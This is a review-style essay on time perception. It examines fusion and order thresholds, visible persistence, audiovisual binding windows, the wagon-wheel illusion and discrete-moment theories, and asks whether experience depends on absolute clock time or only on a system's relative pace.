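# Integration windows, the specious present and whether consciousness has an absolute timescale

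## The durations at issue and what "absolute" could mean

Time perception is the field of psychology and neuroscience that studies how people perceive simultaneity, order, duration and change. Exner, Wundt and other researchers in Germany began timing perception in the laboratory in the second half of the nineteenth century, and certain durations have recurred in experiments ever since. Two flashes that come close enough together look like one. Features of a moving object that reach the eye at different moments merge into a single appearance. People seem to experience a melody or a waving hand as a stretch of time, not as a series of instants. Philosophers and psychologists call this short span, which a person seems to experience all at once as now, the specious present, a term William James popularized in 1890.

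These durations may show that experience needs a certain amount of physical time, so that a process lasting only a microsecond could not be an experience, or could be only a vanishingly short one. Or they may only reflect the speed of human neurons, in which case they would be shorter in a faster brain, and its owner would notice nothing odd. "How long an experience lasts" has several meanings, which need to be distinguished before any evidence can bear on the choice.

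### Three ranges

The shortest range runs from roughly 30 to 100 milliseconds (ms, thousandths of a second). Cinema depends on it. The projector shows 24 still pictures a second, one about every 42 ms, and the audience sees continuous motion. Hoerl (2026), in *Time Perception*, traces two thresholds relevant to this range to work by Hirsh and Sherrick in 1961. The fusion threshold is the shortest gap at which a person perceives two brief stimuli as two rather than one. The order threshold is the shortest gap at which the person can say which came first. The two differ most in hearing. Wittmann (2011), in *Moments in time*, reviews the experiments and reports that listeners notice that two short sounds are not simultaneous when only 2 or 3 ms separate them, while the gap must be some tens of milliseconds for sight and touch. People need about 20 to 60 ms to tell the order, whichever sense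 they use. The lower limit of this range is therefore approximate, and the fusion threshold for hearing falls well below it.

The next durations to consider are a few hundred milliseconds long. When a car drives past at night, streetlights change how its paint looks and trees hide parts of it, yet an onlooker still sees one car of one colour. Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, use this example to explain why a visual system would pool signals along an object's path. An integration window is the period within which it pools them. In their experiment, small sideways shifts in a moving stream of lines merged even when observers tried to keep them apart. The merging lasted at least 290 ms in every observer and up to 450 ms in some. Wittmann gives a figure of the same order for speech, where lip movements and a mismatched syllable fuse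 into one illusory syllable if they start within about 200 ms of each other.

The specious present has the longest range, from about half a second to several seconds. Wittmann borrows an example from the philosopher Dan Lloyd: when Paul McCartney sings "Jude", the "Hey" is no longer sounding but is somehow still there for the listener. The length of the specious present is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present* gives philosophers' estimates between about 0.3 and 1.5 seconds, and Hoerl describes a "subjective present" of 2 to 3 seconds in the psychological literature.

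Singhal and Srinivasan (2025), in *Deciphering temporal scales of visual awareness*, divide the timescales a little differently, into 30–50 ms, 200–500 ms and 3–5 seconds. They think all three are involved in every moment of seeing. If they are right, it is a mistake to ask which of the three is the real length of a moment, because a 40 ms order threshold and a 2 second present can both be correct measurements of different things.

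### Four durations in one act of seeing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four durations involved in seeing a shooting star: how long the event lasts, how long its light stimulates the eye, how long the experience lasts by the clock, and how long the experience feels.

The four durations agree closely most of the time. Music would be impossible otherwise, since a violinist relies on notes of equal length being heard as equal. But any two adjacent durations on the list can differ. The event and the stimulus differ in length if something stretches or compresses a sound on its way to the observer. The stimulus and the experience differ when the stimulus is very brief. A flash of 1 ms can produce a visual experience of 100 to 400 ms, which is why people can write their names in the dark with a moving torch. (The experience also starts about 60 to 500 ms late, but this delay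 does not change its length.) The experience as measured by the clock differs from the experience as felt when a minute spent watching a pan of water seems much longer.

The distinction affects what "a specious present of one second" means. On the extensional model, an experience of change is itself spread out in time, so experiencing a one-second streak takes about a second. On the retentional model, the experience is a momentary state whose content covers the last second or so. One second would be the duration of the experience on the first model and the duration it represents on the second. A finding about how long some neural process takes would therefore bear on the two models differently.

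Special relativity implies that observers in relative motion can disagree about how much time separates two events. Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues that an experience still has an objective duration, which is the time on an ideal clock that travels with the person having the experience. Every observer will agree on what that clock reads. In what follows, "absolute" duration means a number of seconds on that clock, as opposed to a comparison with the subject's other processes. It does not mean a universal time in Newton's sense.

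Felt duration also differs from judged duration, which is a matter of what people believe about how much time has passed. Mogensen gives the example of a person who is in pain for six minutes but believes, during it and ever after, that it lasted five. The mistaken belief doesn't spare the person any pain. Mogensen also cites some evidence that the two are psychologically distinct. In studies by Droit-Volet and colleagues, people's reports of time passing quickly or slowly were unrelated to their estimates of how long a tone lasted, for tones of up to about half a minute. Even so, nearly all published experiments measure judgements. Psychologists call duration "experienced" when participants know in advance that they will have to time something, and "remembered" when they do not, but Hoerl points out that both groups answer afterwards and from memory. Reports of how quickly time passed are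 not a clean measure of feeling either, because some people who say that time flew have only looked at a clock and been surprised.

A further ambiguity, harder to clear up, is whether an experience has a felt duration of its own, distinct from how long the event experienced seems to last. In the oddball illusion, a stimulus that differs from the others in a series seems to last longer than they do, though it does not. That is an error about an external event, and the experience of the oddball may or may not have a longer felt duration as well. Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, argues that extended stretches of experience have no built-in felt length, only a length they seem to have had when the subject looks back on them. Most of the debate about fast and slow minds assumes that they do have one, so if Lee is right, some of its questions are badly posed.

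### Uniform scaling

The clearest way to separate dependence on clock time from dependence on pace is to imagine a system in which everything speeds up or slows down together. If x(t) is the complete state of the system at time t, including every voltage, concentration and connection, then the uniformly scaled system follows x(kt). When k = 2, it passes through the same states in the same order in half the time.

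A time constant measures how fast a process runs. If a neuron's voltage decays as e^(−t/T), then in a system running k times faster it decays as e^(−kt/T), or e^(−t/(T/k)), so the time constant is T/k. Every time constant is divided by the same k, so the ratios between durations stay the same. For example, a specious present of 1 second is 20 times as long as an integration window of 50 ms. At double speed they last 500 ms and 25 ms, and at a thousand times the original speed they last 1 ms and 0.05 ms, still a ratio of 20 to 1.

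This does not require thinking of the brain as a computer. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Welfare and felt duration* makes this point by imagining two identical brains that undergo the same physical events, one at twice the speed of the other.

The scaling also applies to the system's internal clock. Many psychologists model human timing with a pacemaker whose pulses collect in a counter. Suppose the pacemaker emits 100 pulses a second. At double speed it emits 200, but a train of thought that used to take a second now takes half a second, so the count is still 100. During an external one-second tone, however, the counter now collects 200 pulses, and it would collect 100 only if the tone were also played at double speed. Keeping everything inside the system the same therefore requires scaling its inputs too.

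Lee uses two characters, Slowly and Quickly, to illustrate the case where the inputs stay unchanged. A one-second tone feels to Slowly the way a two-second tone feels to Quickly. Slowly's internal clock might simply run faster, making the world seem to go by more slowly. Neither need be misperceiving anything, since each may be correctly registering the tone's length relative to processes in their own head.

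### The absolute-time view and the relative-time view

On the absolute-time view, clock duration itself helps determine the facts about experience. The view has two versions, and a person can hold either without the other.

The existence version concerns whether there is any experience. If a human brain ran a thousand times faster, an experience that involves 50 ms of neural activity would involve only 50 microseconds. Someone who believes that experience needs at least, say, a millisecond of activity must conclude that the experience would vanish, even though the same states would occur in the same order and with the same relative timing. There could also be an upper limit, for systems that run too slowly. The felt-duration version concerns how long an experience feels. On this version, the faster brain may be as conscious as the slower one, but if it went through an hour's worth of pain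 in half an hour, at double speed, the pain would feel half as long.

On the relative-time view, only the relative speeds of a system's own processes matter, so changing them all by the same factor leaves experience unchanged. The compressed hour of pain still feels like an hour, and a brain running at double speed for a whole hour by the clock goes through what feels like two. Lee takes this to be common sense, since people offered an hour of pain at normal speed or an hour of equal intensity at double speed would choose the normal speed. He admits that his own theory makes that preference hard to justify. Mogensen argues against using felt duration to measure how bad a pain is. That is a claim about welfare, and one could accept it while holding the relative-time view about how long the pain feels.

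Those who hold the relative-time view can accept that timing matters to consciousness. If one process in a brain slows down and the rest do not, the ratios between their durations change, so on either view experience may change too. The two views disagree only about changes that preserve every ratio. Such changes alter behaviour only in its speed, because a person whose brain processes and inputs are all sped up by the same factor presses the same buttons and says the same words, only sooner. That person's reports therefore could not directly settle which view is right.

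Finding the same number of milliseconds in all human beings would not settle the question either. Suppose the order threshold were exactly 40 ms in every person alive. On the existence version, 40 ms could be the shortest time in which an experience of order can occur. On the felt-duration version, human neurons determine the number, and clock time then fixes how long the result feels. On the relative-time view, we would also expect a constant, because human brains are built of similar cells, work at nearly the same temperature and therefore run at nearly the same pace.

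Neuroscientists sometimes use "absolute time" in a narrower sense, which can cause confusion. *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information within a constrained and context-invariant temporal window* (2025) describes a test in which the experimenters stretched and compressed sounds by a factor of two to see whether the neurons' integration windows would change to match. The windows stayed the same, and the researchers concluded that they reflect absolute time. But the experiment changed only the speed of the sounds. A window that depends entirely on the neurons' own time constants would also have stayed the same, so the result fits the relative-time view as well as it fits the absolute-time view.

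### What to ask of the evidence

The windows that Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues measured differed between observers by more than half of the shortest value, and fusion thresholds differ about tenfold between hearing and sight. Variation this large makes it harder to identify one duration as the timescale of consciousness. It does not refute the existence version, because supporters can place the minimum far below anything measured in people.

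An integration window could be the duration of an experience or of the processing that comes before it. Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2024), in *Temporal windows of unconscious processing cannot easily be disrupted*, describe windows of up to 450 ms as unconscious processing that precedes the percept. If so, the window measures how long the brain takes to prepare an experience, which could itself be shorter or longer. Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, class all units of up to a few hundred milliseconds as nonconscious and reserve consciousness for the moment, lasting seconds, into which the brain integrates them. They also warn against equating neural integration with experience at any timescale. Elliott and Giersch (2016), in *What Happens in a Moment*, found signs that the brain handles some events within a "psychological moment" of 50 to 60 ms one after another,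 whereas an older tradition treated everything within that moment as simultaneous for the brain.

The duration may vary with the speed of the stimulus, the difficulty of the task, the observer, the species and the physical state of the brain. *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration* (2023) argues that the window for merging visual features depends on processing load rather than stimulus evidence. Hoerl lists attention, emotion, drugs and body temperature among the many things that shift people's judgements of time. Temperature is of special interest because it affects the pace of neural processes themselves. If cooling a brain lengthened its windows in proportion to the slowing of its other processes, the result would fit the relative-time view. It would not be decisive, since a supporter of the felt-duration version could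 accept it and add that the cooled person's experiences also feel longer. A window that kept its length in milliseconds while the processes around it slowed down would be more surprising, and would need an explanation other than the general pace of the brain.

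## Experiments on how close together two events can be before they seem one

The oldest measurements of these durations come from experiments in which a person sees two flashes, hears two clicks or feels two taps in quick succession and answers a question about them. The experimenter varies the gap to find the shortest one at which the answers become reliable. The result depends a good deal on whether the question is "One or two?", which measures the fusion threshold, or "Which came first?", which measures the order threshold.

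### How a threshold is measured

In *Evidence against independence of peripheral latencies and central threshold in temporal-order perception*, Kelber and Ulrich (2026) ran a version of the experiment with five participants, who each completed 20,000 trials over 20 days. Each trial began with half a second of darkness and silence, followed by a flash or a click lasting about 8 ms and then a second one 0 to 200 ms later. When a flash was paired with a click, participants pressed one of three buttons to report "light first", "sound first" or "simultaneous". Short blocks of these trials alternated with blocks that used two lights.

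These experiments need many trials because someone who can't tell which of two events came first will still guess right half the time. Researchers then plot the percentage of each answer against the gap between the events. If participants must choose between "sound first" and "light first", the curve is S-shaped, and *Perception of Synchrony between the Senses* (2012) explains how to read two quantities from it. The point of subjective simultaneity is the gap at which the answers split evenly, where the two events presumably seem closest to simultaneous. The just noticeable difference, a measure of precision, is half the distance between the 25% and 75% points. If participants say only whether the events were simultaneous, the curve is bell-shaped, its peak marks the point of subjective simultaneity, and its width measures precision.

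Both tasks are open to bias. To call two events simultaneous, a person must decide how close is close enough, and a lenient rule widens the bell curve without any change in perception. In the order task, a person who says "sound first" whenever in doubt shifts the midpoint. When van Eijk and colleagues gave the same people both tasks, the points of subjective simultaneity from the two tasks did not correlate. In *A Psychophysical Investigation of Differences between Synchrony and Temporal Order Judgments*, Love, Petrini and colleagues (2013) think the two tasks are unlikely to measure the same perceptual mechanism.

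### One event or two

In the nineteenth century, Exner could hear two snaps of an electric spark as separate when they were only about 2 ms apart. He could see two neighbouring sparks as successive only when the gap was at least 44 ms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Relevant Empirical Findings (Psychology, Psychophysics, Neuroscience)* reports that Pockett repeated his work in 2003 with modern equipment. Her participants began to see two flashes at 45 to 50 ms, much as Exner had. They could tell a pair of clicks 2 ms apart from a single click, but they did not hear two distinct sounds until the gap reached 10 to 20 ms. The familiar figure of 2 or 3 ms for hearing therefore depends partly on whether listeners must hear two sounds or only tell the pair from a single click.

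In a recent review, *Perceiving temporal structure within and between the senses*, Di Stefano and Spence (2025) put the minimum gap at 2 ms for clicks, 6 to 17 ms for pure tones, 10 ms for touch and 50 to 100 ms for sight. They warn that these values vary with the method, the brightness or loudness of the stimuli and the part of the body touched. For instance, *Event timing in human vision* gives 20 to 30 ms for touch. The ranking of the senses varies less, with hearing the quickest and sight the slowest. *Keep your finger on the pulse* likewise reports that gaps are detected better by touch than by sight.

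Di Stefano and Spence attribute much of the variation in fusion thresholds to the sense organs, which have different receptors and nerve fibres. If they are right, a threshold of 50 ms in vision may reflect the properties of the eye more than those of consciousness.

### Which came first, and Pöppel's 30 ms

Order thresholds looked more promising as evidence of a central mechanism. In 1959 Hirsh had found that listeners needed a gap of about 20 ms to say which of two sounds came first, whatever the sounds' frequency, bandwidth or duration. In 1961 he and Sherrick extended the test to lights in two positions, sounds in two ears and touches on two fingers, and then to mixed pairs such as a light and a sound. The threshold, defined as the gap at which people were right 75% of the time, was again about 20 ms for every pairing. Since the senses differ so much in their fusion thresholds, Hirsh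 and Sherrick inferred that a single mechanism, separate from the senses, puts events in order.

The German psychologist Ernst Pöppel put the figure slightly higher. He found that people perceive two events as successive only if they are at least 30 ms apart, whichever sense is involved. He proposed that the brain handles events in units of about this length, so events seem simultaneous when their signals arrive within one unit and successive when they don't. A unit common to all the senses would be a natural candidate for a basic timescale of experience. The main evidence for it is that the minimum gap is about the same in each sense. Pöppel also proposed a present of about three seconds, which is a separate idea with its own evidence.

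That agreement has not held up well. Hirsh and Sherrick's participants were highly practised, and practice has a large effect. Efron (1973), in *Conservation of temporal information by perceptual systems*, contrasts their 20 ms threshold with about 60 ms in untrained people. In an experiment by Broadbent and Ladefoged, the threshold started above 150 ms and dropped steeply as listeners got used to the task. A defender of the common unit could reply that beginners use poor strategies and that practice brings everyone down to the true value.

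Kelber and Ulrich's 20,000 trials test that reply. Their three-button task also lets them separate the central mechanism from delays in the eyes, ears and nerves. Suppose the sound comes d milliseconds after the light, and its signal takes L milliseconds longer than the light's to reach the central mechanism. The signals then arrive L + d apart. If the mechanism has a threshold C, the person will answer "light first" when L + d is at least C, "sound first" when it is −C or less, and "simultaneous" in between. On average, the switch from "simultaneous" to "light first" happens at d = C − L, and the switch to "sound first" at d = −C − L. The distance between the two switches is 2C, which doesn't depend on L, so a difference in delay between the eyes and ears doesn't affect the estimate of C.

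A common unit should give the same C for every kind of pair, but C was between 14 and 37 ms for two lights and between 59 and 143 ms for a light and a sound. The participant with the lowest value for lights had the highest for the mixed pair. There were only five participants, including Kelber himself, but the difference was large in each of them, and they had far more practice than most studies allow. People may be more lenient about calling a light and a sound simultaneous, in which case C measures that leniency in addition to any unit in the brain.

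These results are consistent with a wider survey, *The perceived present* (White, 2020), which reports thresholds within single senses from under 1 ms to over 100 ms, with no peak in the distribution. White considers about 20 ms the shortest gap at which there is convincing evidence that people perceive a difference in time, but he adds that this does not mean perception advances in 20 ms steps. The evidence supports something like a lower limit, which practised people reach in favourable conditions, rather than a common unit.

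### Timing information without perceived order

Some of the thresholds below 20 ms come from people who answer correctly without perceiving any order. White cites a study by Henning and Gaskell in which listeners correctly ordered brief sounds only about 0.2 ms apart. They could do this because the two orders sounded like different pronunciations of a consonant.

To study this effect, Efron played two trained listeners a pair of overlapping 17 ms tones, one starting slightly before the other, and half a second later played the same tones in the same or the opposite order. The listeners heard each pair as a single sound, like a chord, and could not say which tone had come first. Yet when the tones differed enough in pitch, they could tell the two orders apart even if one tone led by only 2 ms. They experienced the order as a difference in quality, because the later tone dominated what they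 heard and high-then-low sounded lower than low-then-high. Efron found similar effects in vision and touch.

The clearest case is how people locate sounds. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right, and White notes that the auditory system can resolve such differences on a scale of microseconds. Yet people hear only one sound, off to the left. Durgin and Sternberg (2002), in *The Time Of Consciousness And Vice Versa*, suggest on similar grounds that consciousness may be much coarser in time than the processing that underlies it.

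Supporters of the existence version of the absolute-time view, on which experience needs some minimum of clock time, can point out that neurons register differences of microseconds between the ears, while the experience of succession seems to need about 20 ms. But this gap may also arise because later stages of processing take longer than the first comparison between the ears. If so, a uniformly faster brain would have a proportionally lower threshold for succession. The experiments do not favour either explanation.

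### Brief flashes and the shortest percept

A very brief flash seems to last longer than it does, an effect called visible persistence. Experimenters often measure it by playing a click and asking participants whether it came before or after the light appeared or, on other trials, before or after the light went out. The time between the click that best matches the light's appearance and the one that best matches its disappearance is the flash's apparent duration. Weichselgartner and Sperling (1985), in *Continuous Measurement of Visible Persistence*, say persistence typically lasts 100 to 300 ms. They refined the method by placing a steady light beside the flash and asking whether the click came before or after the flash had faded below the steady light's brightness. By using five brightnesses of the steady light, they traced the whole rise and fall of the flash's apparent brightness.

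They concede that such judgements have no right answer, and that the method is partly a study of how people use the word "see". Another approach is to set a task that does have a right answer. In one such task, the experimenter flashes two halves of a grid of dots, one after the other, and the participant has to find the one dot missing from the whole. This is easy only if the participant can still see the first half when the second appears. The two approaches give broadly similar durations.

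Persistence gets shorter as the flash gets longer. According to White, it lasts at most about 120 ms for a very brief flash and disappears for a flash of 120 ms, so the combined duration of flash and persistence stays roughly the same.

Robert Efron, an American neurologist, found something similar in hearing and drew a bold conclusion from it. Penner (1975), in *The perception of offset*, describes his experiment of 1970. Listeners heard a burst of noise in one ear and a half-second tone in the other, and adjusted the timing until the tone seemed to start just as the noise stopped. For short bursts they set the tone too late, by an amount D that fitted a simple rule:

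D = T − d, for bursts of length d up to T, with T about 130 ms.

A 10 ms burst seemed to end 120 ms after it actually did, and a 100 ms burst seemed to end 30 ms after it did, so both seemed to end about 130 ms after they began. Efron concluded that any stimulus shorter than about 120 to 130 ms produces a percept of the same minimum length, which he put at 120 to 170 ms for hearing and 120 to 240 ms for sight. Above that minimum, percepts lengthened smoothly rather than in multiples of the minimum. Efron argued in *The measurement of perceptual durations* (1972) that consciousness, which philosophers had called unmeasurable, can be measured in time.

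Penner repeated the experiment and got different results. On Efron's rule, each extra millisecond of noise should reduce the error by a millisecond, a slope of −1. Penner's two listeners had slopes of −0.64 and −0.02. To explain this, Penner supposed that the response to a sound fades gradually and that listeners differ in how much fading they count as the end. If a listener waits for a fraction a of the fade, the slope is a − 1. A listener who reports the end as soon as the fade begins (a = 0) reproduces Efron's result, while one who waits until it is nearly complete (a = 0.98) shows almost no effect of duration. The same fading response can therefore yield a minimum percept of 130 ms or no minimum. This undermines the claim to have measured exactly how long the percept lasts, but it doesn't refute the idea that sensation outlasts a brief sound.

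A later stimulus can also change how people see an earlier one. If a red disc appears for 10 ms and a green one replaces it for another 10 ms, people see one yellow flash. When one shape follows another, the second can hide the first, which is called backward masking. In an experiment by Bachmann and Allik, two shapes appeared in the same place 50 to 100 ms apart, and people named the second correctly about 70% of the time and the first only about 30%. Features of moving objects can merge over much longer periods, up to 450 ms in experiments by Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues.

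### Binding sight and sound

The brain takes about 50 ms to process a sight and about 10 ms to process a sound, but sound travels far more slowly than light. At 330 metres per second, sound takes 40 ms to travel about 13 metres, which offsets its faster processing. Only events at roughly that distance produce signals that reach the sensory areas of the cortex together. Yet a person talking across a table does not seem out of step with their own voice, so perception must tolerate or correct some mismatch.

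The gap people tolerate between sight and sound depends on the event. *Temporal mechanisms of multimodal binding* (2009) gives a window of 50 to 60 ms for sights and sounds in general. For speech, van Wassenhove and colleagues found a 203 ms window, from sound leading by 76 ms to sound lagging by 127 ms. Dixon and Spitz showed people films in which sound and picture drifted apart by 51 ms every second. Viewers noticed the mismatch in speech when the sound was 131 ms early or 258 ms late, and in a hammer hitting a peg when it was 75 ms early or 188 ms late. People may tolerate late sound better because they are used to light arriving first.

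Two events can combine in perception even when they don't seem simultaneous. When lip movements don't match a spoken syllable, people can hear an illusory syllable, even if the sound lags by 180 ms. They can hear it even when they can reliably tell whether the sound or the lip movement came first. Hirschhorn, Kahane and colleagues (2021), in *Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited*, point out that researchers use "temporal integration window" both for the longest delay over which two events still have a combined effect and for the brain's temporal resolution. In the speech example, these two differ in the same person at the same moment.

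Attention can shift the point of subjective simultaneity by more than 100 ms. In experiments by Spence and colleagues, a light had to precede a touch by 155 ms to seem simultaneous with it when people attended to touch, but by only 22 ms when they attended to vision. In a similar study with brain recordings, attention shifted the point by 38 ms but sped up the early visual response by only 4 ms, so most of the shift must have had another cause.

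Repeated exposure also shifts the audiovisual window. After many flashes and sounds separated by the same delay, people begin to perceive pairs with that delay as simultaneous, as Fujisaki and colleagues and Vroomen and colleagues showed in 2004. White cites later work in which this recalibration occurred with delays of 200 ms or more. Practice, by contrast, narrows the window. Kelber and Ulrich list several studies in which training made people better at detecting small asynchronies, in both simultaneity and order tasks. Because the window changes with exposure and practice, it is a poor candidate for a fixed minimum of clock time. It is not a simple index of neural speed either, since these experiments did not alter the general pace of the participants' neurons.

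### From a threshold to the length of an experience

The values below come from different tasks, and most of them are not durations of anything a person experiences.

| Task | Sense | Value | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a gap between two stimuli | Hearing | 2 ms (clicks), 6–17 ms (tones) | Fusion threshold | Di Stefano and Spence |
| Detect a gap between two stimuli | Touch | 10 ms | Fusion threshold | Di Stefano and Spence |
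| Detect a gap between two stimuli | Sight | 50–100 ms | Fusion threshold | Di Stefano and Spence |
| Say which came first | Hearing, sight or touch | About 20 ms trained, 60 ms untrained | Order threshold | Efron |
| Say which came first, or "simultaneous" | Sight with hearing | 59–143 ms | Central threshold, without sensory delays | Kelber and Ulrich |
| Say whether voice and lips are in time | Sight with hearing | 203 ms | Full width of the synchrony window | *Perception of Synchrony between the Senses* |
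| Match clicks to the start and end of a flash | Sight | 100–300 ms | Visible persistence | Weichselgartner and Sperling |
| Match a tone to the end of a noise | Hearing | About 130 ms | Shortest percept, on Efron's reading | Penner |

A threshold shows which differences in timing a person can detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if two flashes 30 ms apart look successive, it doesn't follow that each experience lasts 30 ms. Each flash may remain visible for 100 ms or more, so the two experiences would overlap for most of their length. White similarly proposes that perceptual information carries a kind of label marking it as present for up to about 100 ms. Two events 30 ms apart would then both count as present for about 70 ms, even though the person perceives one as earlier.

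Matching a click to the start and end of a flash comes closer to measuring a duration. Any delay before the click reaches consciousness affects both matches equally, so it cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one from the other. But the result still depends on the participant's rule for deciding when a fading light has gone. Even a perfect match would give only how long the flash seemed to last. On the retentional model, that apparent duration is part of what the experience represents, and it may differ from how long the experience itself lasts.

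## Experiments on whether perception is discrete or continuous

If a flash seems to last 130 ms, the person may have gone on seeing it for 130 ms. Or the brain may have taken some time to work out how long the flash lasted, then made the person aware of it in one step, along with the flash's colour and position. Discrete perception is the view that the content of experience changes only at separate moments, like the picture on a cinema screen. If this view is right, the interval between changes may be a natural timescale for experience, depending on what happens during the interval.

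### Fixed moments and a moving window

In papers from 1949 and 1956, J. M. Stroud proposed that perception comes in "psychological moments" of about 100 ms, ranging from 50 to 200 ms. On this theory, the brain combines everything that arrives within one moment and loses the order in which it arrived, and people infer movement from differences between successive moments. White (2018), in *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?*, reviews this proposal and its many successors and finds none of them well supported.

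One early estimate of the moment's length came from experiments by the psychologist Albert Michotte, who showed people a moving object touching a stationary one, which then moved off. Viewers normally see the collision as causing the second object to move, and they still did when Michotte delayed its movement by up to 56 ms. With delays of 56 to 140 ms the objects seemed to stick together briefly, and beyond 140 ms the impression of causation almost vanished. Tim Shallice calculated from these figures that a moment lasts about 100 ms. But on Stroud's theory nothing within a moment is felt to have any length, so, as White points out, contact lasting exactly one moment could not look like sticking. Later studies also found causal impressions at much longer delays.

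The psychologist D. A. Allport discussed the hypothesis of discrete moments in 1968, and Elliott and Giersch link his work on perceived simultaneity to an alternative, the travelling moment. In this alternative, the brain pools its input over a short period that moves forward continuously and has no fixed boundaries. If moments are fixed and last 100 ms, two events 60 ms apart will sometimes fall within one moment and sometimes on either side of a boundary, so whether they seem simultaneous depends partly on chance. With a travelling moment of 100 ms, it depends only on the time between them.

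Experiments on visible persistence count against fixed moments. Efron and Lee lit a line on a spinning disc with a strobe lamp. Each flash showed the line at a new angle, and because the images persisted, people saw several lines at once. White argues that if moments were fixed, the number of lines would change in steps as the flashes came closer together, but it changed smoothly. Fixed moments could still produce this result, because moments out of step with the lamp would include two flashes at one time and three at another, and the average could change smoothly. Efron and Lee also found that the images lasted for different times under different lighting. This is harder to reconcile with fixed moments, since the length of a moment would have to depend on brightness.

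Di Lollo and Wilson's experiment is better controlled. They flashed 24 dots on a grid of 25 positions in three groups, A, B and C, and asked people to find the empty position. Group C always appeared 10 ms after group A had gone, and the experimenters varied only how long A stayed on. The longer this was, the more often people mistook A's positions for the empty one. This should not happen if people combine whatever falls within one moment, because the gap between A and C was always the same. The result fits the finding that longer flashes stay visible for less time after they end.

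People's sensitivity to small timing differences is also a problem for discrete moments. If moments last 140 ms, two events 10 ms apart will fall within the same moment 93% of the time, yet several experiments have found that people can detect visual timing differences of less than 10 ms. A defender can reply that a moment may contain the information that one event came before another. Allport made a similar point, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy agrees that discrete processing need not destroy all information about order. But this reply gives up Stroud's definition, because a moment becomes the interval between updates, and the thresholds for simultaneity and order no longer measure its length.

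Proposed lengths for discrete perceptual moments run from under 5 ms to 200 ms, and some of the evidence for them is statistically weak. Pöppel supported his 30 ms unit with reaction times that seemed to bunch at regular intervals. Vroon tested this kind of reasoning by generating 1,200 random values and sorting them into 30 ms bins, and strong peaks appeared at about 45 and 90 ms. Geissler and colleagues proposed a "time quantum" of 4.57 ms and suggested that longer periods are multiples of it. White checked 81 published thresholds and found that 15 of them (18.5%) were close to a multiple, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

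### The wagon wheel in steady light

Wheels in films often seem to turn backwards because each spoke moves most of the way to its neighbour's position between frames, and viewers match it with the wrong spoke. In *The wagon-wheel illusion in continuous light*, Andrews and Purves (2005) discuss a related effect that they had described with colleagues in 1996. People sometimes see a real wheel turn backwards in sunlight, even though no camera or flickering lamp is dividing the scene into frames. Andrews and Purves suggested that the visual system itself divides its input into episodes.

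VanRullen, Reddy and Koch measured the effect in 2005 with rotating patterns of black and white spokes. Reversals were most common when about ten spokes passed a given point each second, even when they defined the pattern in a way that low-level motion detectors respond to poorly. The peak disappeared when people had to attend to something else. The researchers concluded that attention takes a snapshot every 50 to 100 ms. (A possible link between this rate and the brain's alpha rhythm depends on brain recordings.)

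Kline, Holcombe and Eagleman had offered a different explanation in 2004. Many models of motion detection use detectors that compare signals from two neighbouring places after delaying one of them. Suppose a wheel's spokes are moving left and one passes every 100 ms, and a detector for rightward motion compares two points a quarter of the spoke spacing apart. A spoke passes the right-hand point and reaches the left-hand point 25 ms later. If the detector delays the left-hand signal by 75 ms, that signal arrives just as the next spoke passes the right-hand point, as if a spoke had moved to the right. Normally the detectors for leftward motion respond more strongly. After prolonged viewing their response weakens, and the false signal can become the stronger one for a while, so the spokes appear to move right.

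This account fits several features of the illusion. The illusion takes at least 14 seconds to develop, according to Kline and colleagues, while the reversal in films is immediate. The lengths of the reversed periods follow the same kind of statistical distribution as the periods for which people see each of two competing images. When people watched two identical wheels at once, one often appeared to reverse without the other, although both should reverse together if the visual system took snapshots of the whole scene.

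Andrews and Purves accept these observations but not the conclusion. They argue that the brain might sample each object separately, which would be useful because objects move at different speeds. They also object that motion detectors respond to speed, whereas the illusion depends on how many spokes pass per second. But in the example above, the false match depends mainly on the 100 ms between spokes, so a regular pattern would produce a preferred rate without any snapshots.

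The snapshot account also has difficulty explaining why people don't see the illusion more often. Even at the best rate, people in VanRullen's study reported it on no more than 30% of trials, although the supposed sampling would be going on all the time. Arnold and colleagues found that the illusion peaked at ten spokes a second for patterns that differed in brightness and at five for patterns that differed only in colour. They think attention loses track of spokes that pass too quickly. The sampling account is still possible if each object and each feature has its own rate, but then the illusion would not be evidence of a single frame rate for visual experience as a whole.

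Snapshots might also explain other errors in how people see moving objects. When a flash appears level with a moving object, people see the flash lagging behind. *The Flash-Lag, Fröhlich and Related Motion Illusions* explains this by proposing that the visual system divides time into moments of 100 to 150 ms and registers only the object's final position in each. If a moment lasts 120 ms and the flash comes at a random point within it, the object will on average travel for another 60 ms before the moment ends, so it will seem to be ahead. The model has the advantage of needing only one adjustable number, but a good fit to the size of the error does not exclude other causes. The flash might instead prompt the brain to recalculate the object's motion from that point on, or the brain might process the moving object faster than the flash.

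### Two streams of lines

The best evidence for discrete processing comes from a different method, sequential metacontrast. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues showed a vertical line for 20 ms at the centre of a screen, followed by pairs of lines further and further out, each pair also lasting 20 ms. People see two streams spreading from the centre, but they don't see the central line because the next lines mask it. If the lower half of the central line is shifted slightly to the left or right, the whole stream seems to have that shift, although all the later lines are straight.

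The observers attended to one stream and pressed a button to report a left or right shift. When a later line shifted in the opposite direction, the two shifts cancelled and accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. Observers did no better when the experimenters explained the display and asked them to report only the central line's shift. None of the ten could do this when the shifts were 290 ms apart, but about half could at 450 ms. Shifts in the same direction made the answers more accurate, which suggests that the visual system was adding them, because accuracy would not have improved if the later shift had merely hidden the earlier one.

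These results could still come from a travelling window that pools whatever happens within about 450 ms. The decisive test shifted the central line at 0 ms, say to the left, then the line at 330 ms to the right and the line at 490 ms to the left again. The last two shifts are only 160 ms apart, and closer together on the screen too, so a travelling window should merge them at least as readily as the first two. But observers could report the direction of the shift at 490 ms, and could not report the central line's direction because the shift at 330 ms had cancelled it.

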